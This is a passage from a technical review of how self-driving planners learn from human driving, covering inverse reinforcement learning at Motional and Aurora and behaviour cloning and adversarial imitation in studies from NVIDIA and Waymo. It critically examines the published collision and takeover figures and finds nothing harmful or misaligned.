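The last row shows that the hand-written check on the training targets did almost as much to prevent collisions as the time-to-collision feature. When a human stops two metres behind a queue, the closest constant-braking candidate may end inside the last car. If training treats that candidate as the human's choice, the scorer learns to rate running into a queue as good driving. Zeng and colleagues at Uber had a similar result when they removed the penalty for breaking traffic rules. In both cases, much of the safety came from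 rules that engineers had built into the training data or the loss, where they are easy to overlook.

Using the human's own trajectory as the target reduced comfort the most, even though it seems more faithful to the idea of IRL. Recorded driving differs in fine detail from anything the generator produces. A network can learn to recognise that detail, but this does not help when the car is driving, because every candidate then comes from the generator.

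On 3,000 test scenes, the collision rate was 0.005 for IDM, a simple rule, driving the car by itself, 0.003 for DriveIRL without its filter and 0.001 with it. IDM was the most comfortable, scoring 0.898 against 0.830 and 0.815 for the two versions of DriveIRL, although the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan and sometimes created jerk that a real car would not have. The learned scorer had a clearer advantage in matching the human driver, with an average distance from the human's trajectory of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.5 for IDM.

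### Two short drives on the Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, which has heavy traffic, abrupt cut-ins and hotel drop-off zones. A safety driver had to take over in some places, such as construction zones and bus stops, regardless of how well the car was driving.

Without the filter, the car drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route by itself, and the safety driver took over twice because of the car's behaviour. With the filter, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles by itself, and every takeover was mandatory. Driving on public roads was an achievement for an inferred reward, since earlier driving-style studies had been confined to recordings, test tracks and simulators. However, the results are weak evidence for the filter. If takeovers caused by the car's behaviour happened at random at the unfiltered rate of one per 4.4 miles, a 6.9-mile drive would have none about one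 time in five.

### Tree search as a source of candidates

By 2025, Motional's researchers had concluded that the generator was limiting the planner. According to *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), most of DriveIRL's candidates brake or accelerate too much for the scene, and sometimes none of them is suitable. In the 2022 averages, the scorer had looked like the weaker part, because over six seconds the best candidate was typically within 0.31 metres of the human's trajectory, while the scorer's choice was 1.22 metres away. But a fixed set of candidates can be good on average and still contain no suitable one when a car cuts in.

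Their new planner, TreeIRL, finds its candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. In each half second of an eight-second plan, the car can apply a jerk of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second cubed, which gives 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, possible sequences. The search runs for 400 iterations, each with four steps.

1. Start from the present and move down the tree, taking the action with the highest value of Q + ⅕√((M + 1)/(N + 1)) at each point. Q is the average total reward found so far after taking that action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and M is the number of tries for all five actions together. The square root is larger for neglected actions, so the search does not settle too early.
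2. On reaching a new situation, add it to the tree.
3. Let IDM drive from there to the end of the eight seconds, and add up the rewards.
4. Carry the total back up the branch and update Q and N for each action along it.

Tomov and colleagues then keep the whole tree, whereas a standard tree search would carry out the best first action and discard the rest. They follow the most-visited branches first, collect 100 end points and use IDM to extend each one to the full eight seconds. If 400 situations were spread evenly over the tree, they would cover only about the first two seconds. The search goes deeper where the rewards look good, but IDM still supplies a large part of many candidates.

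The search uses a hand-written reward, with hand-set weights on terms for jerk, acceleration, speed, collisions, clearance and stopping distance. The collision penalty is 10 times the square of the relative speed, so hitting a vehicle at a relative speed of 5 metres per second carries a penalty of 250. Driving 5 metres per second below the speed limit carries a penalty of only 0.5 per step. Both figures are before a scaling factor that applies to every term. The search will therefore choose a long delay over even a moderate crash.

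Tomov and colleagues also tried guiding the search with a policy from reinforcement learning. It made the car too cautious, which they attributed to the policy receiving only the state of the car and the vehicle directly ahead, so it could not anticipate a cut-in. A search that relied on the learned policy throughout took 912 milliseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 10 for the version with IDM, and the car needs a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. They chose IDM. The search uses a neural network's predictions of where other vehicles will go, but its own choices follow hand-written rules.

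The planner then uses the inferred reward to pick one of the 100 candidates. For TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving. To find the candidate closest to the human's trajectory, they gave more weight to the first moments than to later ones. A human may pull away because a light turns green three seconds later, which the scorer could not have predicted from the starting scene.

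### Small differences in simulation

The researchers first compared seven planners on 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas. One was the prediction network, which was trained by behaviour cloning and had a collision rate of 0.05 when used as a planner. Another was their own version of Gigaflow, a policy trained by self-play. They dropped these two and IDM, and kept DriveIRL with its filter, DriveIRL without its filter, TreeIRL, and the tree search with no scorer, which drives the most-visited trajectory.

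All four had a collision rate of 0.01. TreeIRL differs from the search alone only in its scorer, which made a modest difference in ordinary traffic. The scorer is meant to choose the most human-like candidate, but it reduced the average distance from the human driver only from 3.82 to 3.75 metres. With the scorer, the car began braking later relative to the human and made slightly less progress, but it accelerated and braked more smoothly.

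The scorer mattered more in 134 difficult cut-ins, where the collision rate fell from 0.31 to 0.19, or from about 42 crashes to 25. Tomov and colleagues assign safety and progress to the search and comfort to the scorer, but note that each also contributed to the other's goals in practice. The scorer may have improved safety in the cut-ins because it uses the whole scene, including a car starting to drift across from the next lane, while the search considers only the vehicle it expects to be directly ahead. DriveIRL with its filter had a still lower collision rate, 0.16, but was the least comfortable of the four.

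A more realistic simulator, which ran Motional's complete driving software on 717 hard scenes, produced similar results. Front collisions ranged from 0.03 per scene for TreeIRL and filtered DriveIRL to 0.05 for unfiltered DriveIRL. These results gave no reason to expect a large gap on the road.

### Four planners on the road

Tomov and colleagues then installed the four planners in Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars and drove them around Las Vegas. The takeover counts below follow from the distances and miles per takeover they reported.

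| Planner | Autonomous miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per car-following failure | Miles per uncomfortable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.43 | 2.57 | 1.74 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.76 | 87.9 | 1.05 |
| Search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.68 | 57.9 | 1.40 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.89 | more than 268.4 | 2.42 |

Tomov and colleagues write that TreeIRL was "close to 2 orders of magnitude" safer than DriveIRL. This fits car-following failures, where the ratio is more than 100. These are takeovers to stop the car hitting the vehicle ahead, and they are the category in which unfiltered DriveIRL did worst. The ratio is 12.5, or about one order of magnitude, for all safety takeovers and about 8 for takeovers at traffic lights.

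They also write that the road results favour TreeIRL "across all metrics", but their figures include exceptions. The cars' own data show one event of mild uncomfortable braking in 64.3 miles for unfiltered DriveIRL and one every 15.8 miles for TreeIRL. The same kind of data show nearly equal rates of sudden brake taps for TreeIRL and the search alone, at one every 1.11 and 1.08 miles. The large gains in comfort come mostly from events that people in the car flagged by hand.

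The comparison with the search alone is again the clearest measure of the scorer's contribution. Adding the scorer raised the distance between takeovers from 7.68 to 17.89 miles, a factor of 2.3. These are the best road data available on what an inferred reward adds to a hand-written planner. But each planner had only about 15 takeovers, so even if these were independent random events, the data would be compatible with an improvement by a factor of anywhere from about 1.1 to 5.

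Of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers, four were at traffic lights and none involved following or cut-ins, so at least 11 had a cause outside the three published categories. Those categories account for all 45 of unfiltered DriveIRL's takeovers. TreeIRL had clearly dealt with the failures that the researchers were counting.

The comparison with DriveIRL is harder to interpret because the planners differed in more than the source of their candidates. DriveIRL's plans went through Lab2Car, a program that turns a plan into a set of constraints and solves an optimisation problem to find a drivable path, which took about 73 milliseconds on average. TreeIRL used a lighter smoother that took about 15 milliseconds with DriveIRL's plans. The researchers had tested both programs with DriveIRL and with the search, and gave each planner the one that suited it. That is fair to the planners, but the table therefore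 compares complete systems.

The hand-written filter in DriveIRL cut takeovers by nearly 80%, but it also doubled the frequency of complaints about slow driving, from one every 5.85 miles to one every 2.84. Filtered DriveIRL had the worst overall comfort of the four, although Phan-Minh and colleagues had written in 2022 that their filter did not compromise comfort. Because the set of candidates is fixed, those left after the filter removes the risky ones may all brake too hard, leaving the scorer no gentle option. The tree search reduces this problem by concentrating its candidates around behaviour that already looks safe.

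Tomov and colleagues partly explain why four planners with similar results in simulation differed so much on the road. A safety driver takes over when the car seems unsafe, but when they replayed takeovers in simulation, they found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Takeovers therefore measure how safe the car feels to an expert, which matters to passengers but differs from a crash rate. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues consider the 2025 results for unfiltered DriveIRL to be in line with those from 2022, but at the 2025 rate of one takeover every 1.43 miles, the 8.8-mile drive in 2022 should have had about six takeovers, and it had two.

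All four planners also handled only part of the driving task. The tree search controls speed along the centre of a lane, so the car cannot change lanes or move over for an obstacle. Adding steering would multiply the number of sequences to search, and Tomov and colleagues expect that IDM would then be too crude to guide the search. They suggest replacing the hand-written reward in the search with one learned from data, which might make the separate scorer unnecessary. That would test IRL much more strongly, because the learned reward would have to score every half-finished manoeuvre the search generated, including crashes. In TreeIRL it scores only candidates that already scored well under a hand-written reward.

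Motional had cars driving with inferred rewards in research trials in 2022 and again by 2025, but these trials do not show what its planner used in 2026.

### Aurora's proposer and ranker

Bagnell, who helped develop LEARCH for off-road robots, later worked on the same problem at Aurora. In July 2024 he described the planner in Aurora's trucks in *AI Alignment*, on the company's website (Bagnell, 2024). The planner has the same structure as Motional's. A proposer suggests a broad set of behaviours, a ranker gives each one a cost, and the truck starts to carry out the best one.

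The ranker learns mainly from expert human driving. Its reward function takes the scene and a trajectory as input, and training fits that function to make the human's driving as probable as possible. Bagnell calls this inverse reinforcement learning and names maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH as the core techniques, but he does not specify the role of each.

Bagnell compares the ranker to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the text so far, and the ranker assigns one to each proposal given the scene. He notes that probabilities and rewards are equivalent under the maximum entropy model. The comparison explains why the same mathematics appears in both fields, but it doesn't show that the method works as well for trucks, where a bad choice can't be undone.

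Hand-written requirements limit the proposer to trajectories that the truck can physically drive. More complicated requirements apply in the ranker as what Bagnell calls invariants, properties that must hold throughout the drive. For example, the truck must not leave the roadway or avoid one collision by causing another. Many invariants cover very rare situations, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Experts may never have encountered such a situation, and their reactions might be poor examples to learn from.

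Software can maintain an invariant about the roadway only if it represents the roadway explicitly. Aurora gives this as one of its arguments against "end-to-end" driving, in which a single network turns sensor readings into a plan. It expects that systems sold as end-to-end will not be purely so in practice. The traffic code contains clear rules that every driver must follow, but Aurora thinks learning is needed for decisions the code doesn't cover, such as how quickly to slow down after being cut off.

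Bagnell's third source of information is preference labels. Where human driving is unavailable or uninformative, people look at virtual tests and judge which of two choices is better. In its usual form, the calculation is maximum entropy IRL with only two candidates. Suppose a wrong-way car is approaching, and the current rewards are 1 for braking hard in the lane and 2 for swerving towards the next one. The model gives braking a probability of 0.27. If an annotator prefers braking, the gradient raises the reward for braking in proportion to the error of 0.73 and lowers the reward for swerving by the same amount. Unlike a recording of good driving, which contains one acceptable choice, a label can compare two bad ones, which may be all the planner has in an emergency.

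DriveIRL has no comparable source of information about danger and relies instead on engineered features, filtered training targets and the safety filter. In principle, Aurora's approach looks better suited to rare events, but Bagnell does not report the amount of training data, a comparison with a hand-written ranker or any test with a part removed. He also does not explain how the ranker combines an invariant with the learned reward, so a violation could rule a proposal out or just add a large penalty. If it rules the proposal out, the learned reward ranks only the proposals that satisfy the invariants.

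The evidence is mixed on whether the description still held in 2026. Bagnell's post was on Aurora's website in April, and in June *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*, the last post in the same series, still linked to it. *AI Transparency*, another Aurora post from July 2024, describes the approach as one the company had been using on the road for years. These posts suggest continuity, although companies often leave old posts online. However, in a 2026 job advert, Aurora sought a researcher on vision-language-action models, which turn images and text directly into actions, to help "rebuild our architecture from the ground up". An advert for exploratory research doesn't prove that the trucks have changed, but the company was evidently considering alternatives.

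### Driverless miles and observers

Aurora began driverless operations between Dallas and Houston in 2025. About six months later, FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reported a total of over 100,000 driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, the total was nearly 440,000 and the network had grown to ten routes (Awan, 2026, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks in USA*). *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) still used the June figure in September.

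Aurora's "driverless" trucks still had a human on board in February 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), and Aurora planned to start runs without an observer in the second quarter. Aurora distinguishes these driverless trips from supervised ones, in which a vehicle operator is responsible for the truck. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls the person on the driverless trips a "partner-requested observer" and says that the second-generation trucks will be able to run without one.

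Those trucks launched in July. *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal 中财网, reported that the truck makers PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing operation without observers. Much of the 440,000 miles must therefore have been driven with someone in the cab. Those miles are still autonomous if the observer left the driving to the truck, but the record contains less evidence about trucks with no one aboard than the total suggests.

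Aurora's total is about 1,600 times TreeIRL's 268 miles and is much stronger evidence that a planner with a learned ranker can operate commercially. The mileages do not show which system drives better, because most of a freight route is motorway, while Motional chose some of the busiest streets in Las Vegas.

Mileage also cannot show how much the learned reward contributes. If the proposer and the invariants excluded every dangerous option, a ranker that chose at random among the rest would brake pointlessly and drive at erratic speeds, but it could still cover the same distance without a crash. A truck with weak invariants might also cover that distance safely because it had learned an excellent reward from people.

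The growth in mileage is no more informative, because it depends on how many trucks Aurora runs, where and for how long. Transport Topics reported that Aurora was operating ten trucks in December 2025, reduced the fleet in early 2026 to prioritise validating new routes, and expected to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of that year. That expansion would increase mileage steeply even if the reward stayed the same.

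An outside audit has the same limitation. According to a June 2026 announcement on Business Wire, Edge Case, which Aurora had hired, reviewed the company's safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to run driverless. A safety case covers the whole system, from brakes and sensors to operating procedures, so it could pass with either a good ranker or a mediocre one constrained by strict rules.

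To isolate the effect of the learned ranker, Aurora would have to run the same trucks on the same routes with a hand-written ranker, under supervision, and count how often the operators intervened. Motional ran this kind of test over 384 miles, comparing TreeIRL with the search alone.

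## Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation in industry

Motional and Aurora each need one program to propose trajectories and another to rank them. Behaviour cloning replaces both with a single network, trained by supervised learning to imitate human drivers. Training does not require running a planner, choosing features for a reward or estimating a partition function. The data needs no manual labelling either, because recordings of human driving already include the driver's actions. A company that wants a better model can record more driving and train a larger network.

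### How small errors compound

Supervised learning assumes that a model will encounter the same kinds of examples in use as in training. Driving breaks this assumption because each action affects the next situation. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far to the right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than human drivers normally get. The training data contain few examples of what to do there, so the next error is likely to be larger. This gap between the situations in the data and those the car reaches by its own driving is called distribution shift.

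Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Bagnell is the same researcher who later described Aurora's ranker. Let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a situation drawn from the human's driving, and let T be the number of decisions in a drive. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

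The square comes from the worst case, in which the policy never returns to familiar situations after its first mistake and gets every later decision wrong. The first mistake has a probability of about ε at each step, and on average half the drive remains when it happens, so the expected number of mistakes is about T × ε × T/2. The table assumes ten decisions a second and an ε of one in 10,000.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Mistakes if the car recovers at once | Mistakes if it never recovers | Upper bound, T²ε |
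|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.06 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0.3 | 408 | 900 |

Real driving falls somewhere between the two middle columns, depending on how well the policy can recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a way to teach recovery, called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action, and the policy retrains on all the data so far. If the expert could always recover from a single mistake with a small, fixed loss, the total loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Using it on a public road would mean letting a partly trained policy get into dangerous situations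 so that a human could label them.

Later theoretical results are more mixed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that cloning with a logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic growth in error, and that the amount of data needed may not depend on the length of the task. This requires the total reward to stay within a fixed range and the class of policies to be simple enough. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless.

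If the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid this exponential growth, even if it infers a reward from them. The planners in earlier sections did not rely on recordings alone, because they also had a model of how the vehicle moves. According to the 2025 paper, cloning can avoid the growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. NVIDIA and Waymo had already tried to create that range artificially.

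### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can also predict human actions accurately for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two networks trained on the same drives. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The first network can predict braking from the light without learning about pedestrians. When it drives by itself, it does not brake, because the light it relies on comes on only after it has braked.

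Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because the light and the braking also occur together in those recordings. Training on more recordings of the same kind does not fix it either.

The car's own recent motion is a more common source of confusion than a dashboard light. A car that is braking now was usually braking a tenth of a second ago, so a network can do well on recordings by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this problem as widespread. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared two networks, identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better), but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and 2.9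 interventions against 1.3. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Uber's cloned planner probably had the same fault.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network with different subsets of its inputs hidden, then find out which subset leads to good driving by asking an expert or letting the network drive, both of which require more than recordings. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) reported state-of-the-art results for cloning in a simulator, but listed the lack of a causal model among the obstacles to using it on real roads, along with biased data and unstable training.

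A scorer with a few hand-chosen features is less likely to make this error, because its designers would not choose the brake light as a feature of a good trajectory.

### NVIDIA's steering network

NVIDIA returned to Pomerleau's 1989 idea with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 250,000 parameters to convert images from a single front camera directly into steering commands. They collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, and kept only footage in which the driver stayed in a lane. They gave curves extra weight so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

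The engineers knew that human driving alone would not be enough to train the network, because it rarely shows how to return from the edge of a lane. They therefore used two extra cameras to record the view from either side of the centre, and software to simulate further shifts and rotations by distorting the images. They labelled each altered image with the steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. The network thus learned to correct its position from labels based on the engineers' rule, without human demonstrations of the correction.

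On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving, and at that rate 98% means one intervention every five minutes. The network also steered for ten miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. These results were impressive for 72 hours of data and no explicit lane detection, but they tested only lane keeping, and the network did not control the car's speed.

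### What ChauffeurNet had to add

Waymo found that pure cloning was not enough even with about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018, *ChauffeurNet*). The network receives a bird's-eye drawing of the scene from Waymo's perception software, showing the road, the traffic lights, the route and other road users as boxes. It outputs a trajectory for a separate controller to follow. Training examples are easy to alter because a program can move the car half a metre and redraw the scene.

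The plain clone could follow lanes and stop for signs and red lights in simple scenes. On narrow streets, however, it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. When Bansal and colleagues started it off-centre on a curve, it failed to recover in all 20 variations. They made four changes to the training:

1. They hid the car's past positions in half of the examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and when driving by itself it would never start to slow down. The plain clone in their tests already included this change.
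2. They shifted the middle of recorded trajectories by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers kept these on purpose.
3. They added losses for hitting objects, leaving the road and straying from the intended path. For each cell of the drawing, the collision loss takes the predicted probability that the car will occupy the cell and counts it only if another object is there.
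4. They switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so that the network would not simply copy the bad driving they had created.

Altering the trajectories let the network recover in half of the off-centre tests, those with lower starting speeds. It still hit parked cars in about half of the 20 tests, and adding the new losses at full imitation weight did not stop these collisions. Only the version with all four changes reduced them to two tests out of 20. However, that version had a new fault, grazing the edge of the road twice while trying to pass a slow car.

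The final model drove far better than the plain clone but predicted recorded human trajectories less accurately, so choosing between them by open-loop error would have favoured the clone.

ChauffeurNet's added losses are hand-written driving costs. An engineer chooses to penalise overlap with another vehicle and decides how much weight to give that penalty relative to imitating the human driver. Uber's penalty for breaking traffic rules and Motional's check on its training targets serve a similar purpose. But Motional's planner can also reject a dangerous trajectory while driving, whereas ChauffeurNet's losses act only during training and leave it no cost for checking a plan afterwards.

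Bansal and colleagues also put the model in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns, but they reported no mileage or takeover counts. They wrote that the model was "not yet fully competitive" with conventional motion planning.

### A discriminator as a temporary reward

Adversarial imitation is a compromise between cloning and IRL. It produces a policy, as cloning does, but the policy learns by driving in a simulator and collecting rewards. A second network, the discriminator, supplies the rewards by judging how human the driving looks. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), each round of training has three steps:

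1. Let the policy drive in the simulator and record its situations and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to output a number D near 1 for human examples and near 0 for the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's actions a reward of −log(1 − D), and improve the policy by reinforcement learning.

An action with a discriminator score of 0.1 earns a reward of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.9 earns 2.30. Human drivers are rarely close to the kerb, so a policy that drifts there earns little, and it can learn to steer back even if no recording shows how. Behaviour cloning provides no such signal in situations the recordings don't cover.

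The discriminator in adversarial imitation compares human driving with the policy's, much as the gradient in maximum entropy IRL subtracts the model's expected state visits from the human's. But the discriminator's reward is useful only while the policy drives differently from the human. If training succeeds completely, the two are indistinguishable, so the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and every action gets the same reward of 0.69 (−ln 0.5). That reward could not be used to rank candidate trajectories or to train a policy for a car with weaker brakes. Developers therefore usually discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

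*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to recordings of motorway traffic, 45 minutes each from US Highway 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 near San Francisco. The policy received 51 numbers, including the distance and relative speed of the nearest vehicle in each of 20 directions. Kuefler and colleagues left out the car's previous action because policies relied on it too much, another example of causal confusion.

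Kuefler and colleagues simulated each of 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times per method. Cloning predicted more accurately for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up. The GAIL policies went off the road far less than the cloned ones and had fewer collisions. Their lane-change rate was the closest to that of real drivers. A hand-written controller also stayed on the road and collided about as often as the better GAIL policy, so adversarial training had only matched simple rules on safety. The GAIL policy also alternated between small left and right turns on straight stretches, which Kuefler and colleagues suggested suppressing by adding a hand-written reward.

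An earlier policy trained with generative adversarial imitation learning controlled one car while the cars around it followed recorded trajectories. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to many interacting vehicles by training a single set of network weights for all of them.

### Adversarial imitation in San Francisco traffic

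Waymo later tested adversarial imitation on city driving. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) used 10 million ten-second segments from more than 100,000 miles driven in San Francisco. A conventional route planner chose the streets, and the learned policy drove along them. Because their simulator was differentiable, they could pass gradients from the discriminator's score at a later time step back to the actions that led to it. GAIL has to estimate these gradients from many noisy trials.

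A segment counted as a success if the car followed its route for the whole ten seconds without colliding or leaving the road. The first two columns of results cover 82,198 segments on the human drivers' original routes. The other two cover 18,593 segments in which the policy had to take a different route from the human.

| Policy | Success, human's route | Collisions, human's route | Success, new route | Collisions, new route |
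|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 98.6% | 0.05% | – | – |
| Behaviour cloning | 94.2% | 4.60% | 80.3% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 97.5% | 1.20% | 88.1% | 4.8% |
| Both losses together | 98.2% | 0.77% | 89.7% | 4.4% |

Adversarial training cut collisions to about a quarter of the cloned policy's rate on familiar routes and to less than half on new ones. All the policies used the same data and similar networks, so this result is strong evidence for closed-loop training.

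Bronstein and colleagues report that their best policy reached 99.6% of the human success rate. That figure makes the policy look better than it was, because most of the human "failures" were departures from the planned route. The policy collided in 0.77% of ten-second segments, or once every 22 minutes of driving, which was about 15 times the collision rate in the recordings. Some of these collisions happened because the other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths and could not react. In a separate set of 4,406 busy scenes on new routes, adding reactive vehicles cut the best policy's collision rate from 14.1% to 7.3%.

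All of this took place in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues expected any imitation model to need hard safety constraints, and suggested that planning might come to consist mostly of verifying the model's proposed trajectories.

### What more data and computation bought

The largest published test of imitation for driving also comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, all of it by human safety drivers and about 310 times as much as ChauffeurNet used. The network receives five seconds of history and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It builds each trajectory from a fixed vocabulary of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Training maximises the probability of the recorded movements, so the method is behaviour cloning applied to several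 road users together.

They trained 84 models, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets. For a budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute. Their small size makes them easier to run on a car's computer, but they need a great deal of data for their size.

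The prediction loss on held-out recordings fell steadily as computation increased, roughly following a power law, although the curve began to flatten. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it flattened because the data were limited, the examples overlapped and the network received a simplified description of the scene. The distance between predicted and recorded trajectories, an open-loop measure, also fell.

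Baniodeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to plan a car's route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The number of failed scenarios also fell as computation increased. In ChauffeurNet, the better predictor was the worse driver, but Bansal and colleagues were comparing different training methods, while Baniodeh and colleagues kept the method the same and changed only its scale. Open-loop error can therefore be a good guide to whether a larger version of a model will drive better, but a bad guide to which of two methods to use.

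Baniodeh and colleagues decline to call the closed-loop trend in driving performance a law, and their budgets spanned little more than a factor of 100. A scenario counted as failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human, so total failures could fall without an equal fall in collisions.

The planner in these tests was not a pure clone either. Every tenth of a second, it sampled 128 trajectories from the network and chose the one with the lowest value of

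average distance to the other samples − α × (progress − average progress)

The first term favours the manoeuvre that most samples share, and the second favours progress along the route. The researchers tuned α separately for each model to make them about equally assertive. The scorer was hand-written and the candidates were learned, the opposite of DriveIRL.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to drive by observing other vehicles. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations from Waymo's own cars. Any car on the road could therefore supply training data, although Waymo's sensors recorded all the data in this experiment.

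The study did not test a version with an inferred reward, so it does not show whether IRL would have gained as much from the same data. Motional trained TreeIRL's scorer on 1,360 hours of data, about 1/330 of the amount used in the study.

### Imitation in the companies' current systems

Other researchers can examine the experiments in these papers, but outsiders must rely mostly on companies' own descriptions of the software they run on the road. Those descriptions rarely include comparisons or ablation tests.

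Waymo seems to have moved away from imitating human drivers. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company used to rely heavily on manual driving data, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A learned "critic" flags poor driving by its cars, and software generates better alternatives, which become training data. If the policy copies those alternatives, it is still learning by imitation, but from corrected machine driving. Waymo also trains the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation.

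The critic is the part of this system that most resembles a learned reward. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says it judges safety, compliance with traffic law and the comfort of braking. Waymo does not explain whether the critic learned its standards from human driving, human ratings or written rules, so the critic can't count as evidence for IRL.

Waymo also runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The company argues that a single network that turns camera input into steering would be too hard to understand. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive warned that even the best AI models "hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its competitors rely on single-network systems, but the extra layer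 is consistent with what its researchers wrote about imitation in 2018 and 2022.

Older research is a poor guide to the current systems of NVIDIA and Wayve, a London self-driving company. NVIDIA's 2016 network controlled only steering. A 2023 scaling study by Hu and colleagues at Wayve, summarised by Baniodeh and colleagues, used 4,700 hours of driving and found that larger models generated better video of road scenes. This does not show that larger models drive better.

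Tesla describes the heaviest reliance on imitation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company replaced its hand-written driving commands with an end-to-end network in 2024, first for city driving and then, in late September, for the rest. Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated page about its supervised driving system, describes the core of the system as a neural network that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. The page doesn't rule out other kinds of training or explain how Tesla decides which human driving is good enough to copy. That decision involves a judgement about what the car should prioritise.

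In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, made the broader claim that training on human driving teaches the network subtle value judgements, such as whether to avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. This is close to what Russell hoped to achieve with IRL, but without an explicit reward. The network may well make such trade-offs as people do, but they are harder to check. Abbeel and Ng could spot an odd weight on collisions by reading their short list of weights, which a network that turns camera images into driving commands doesn't have.

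## Hand-written costs, simple rewards and human ratings

A planner with a hand-written cost expresses driving trade-offs as numbers that an engineer can read and change. Engineers also write rewards for reinforcement learning, and some newer methods take their reward from people's judgements of driving. All of these do the job IRL was meant to do, but they get their information about good driving from different sources. A demonstration records what a driver did, a rating or comparison records what somebody thought of a trajectory, and a hand-written metric records what an engineer decided in advance. Researchers use the label "IRL" loosely, so a method's training signal is a better guide to how it works than its name.

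### The terms of Baidu's planning cost

The EM planner in Baidu's Apollo platform is a well-documented example of a planner that uses hand-written costs. For each lane the car could use, it chooses a path and then a speed along that path. It then picks the best lane. Baidu later tried to tune the speed cost automatically.

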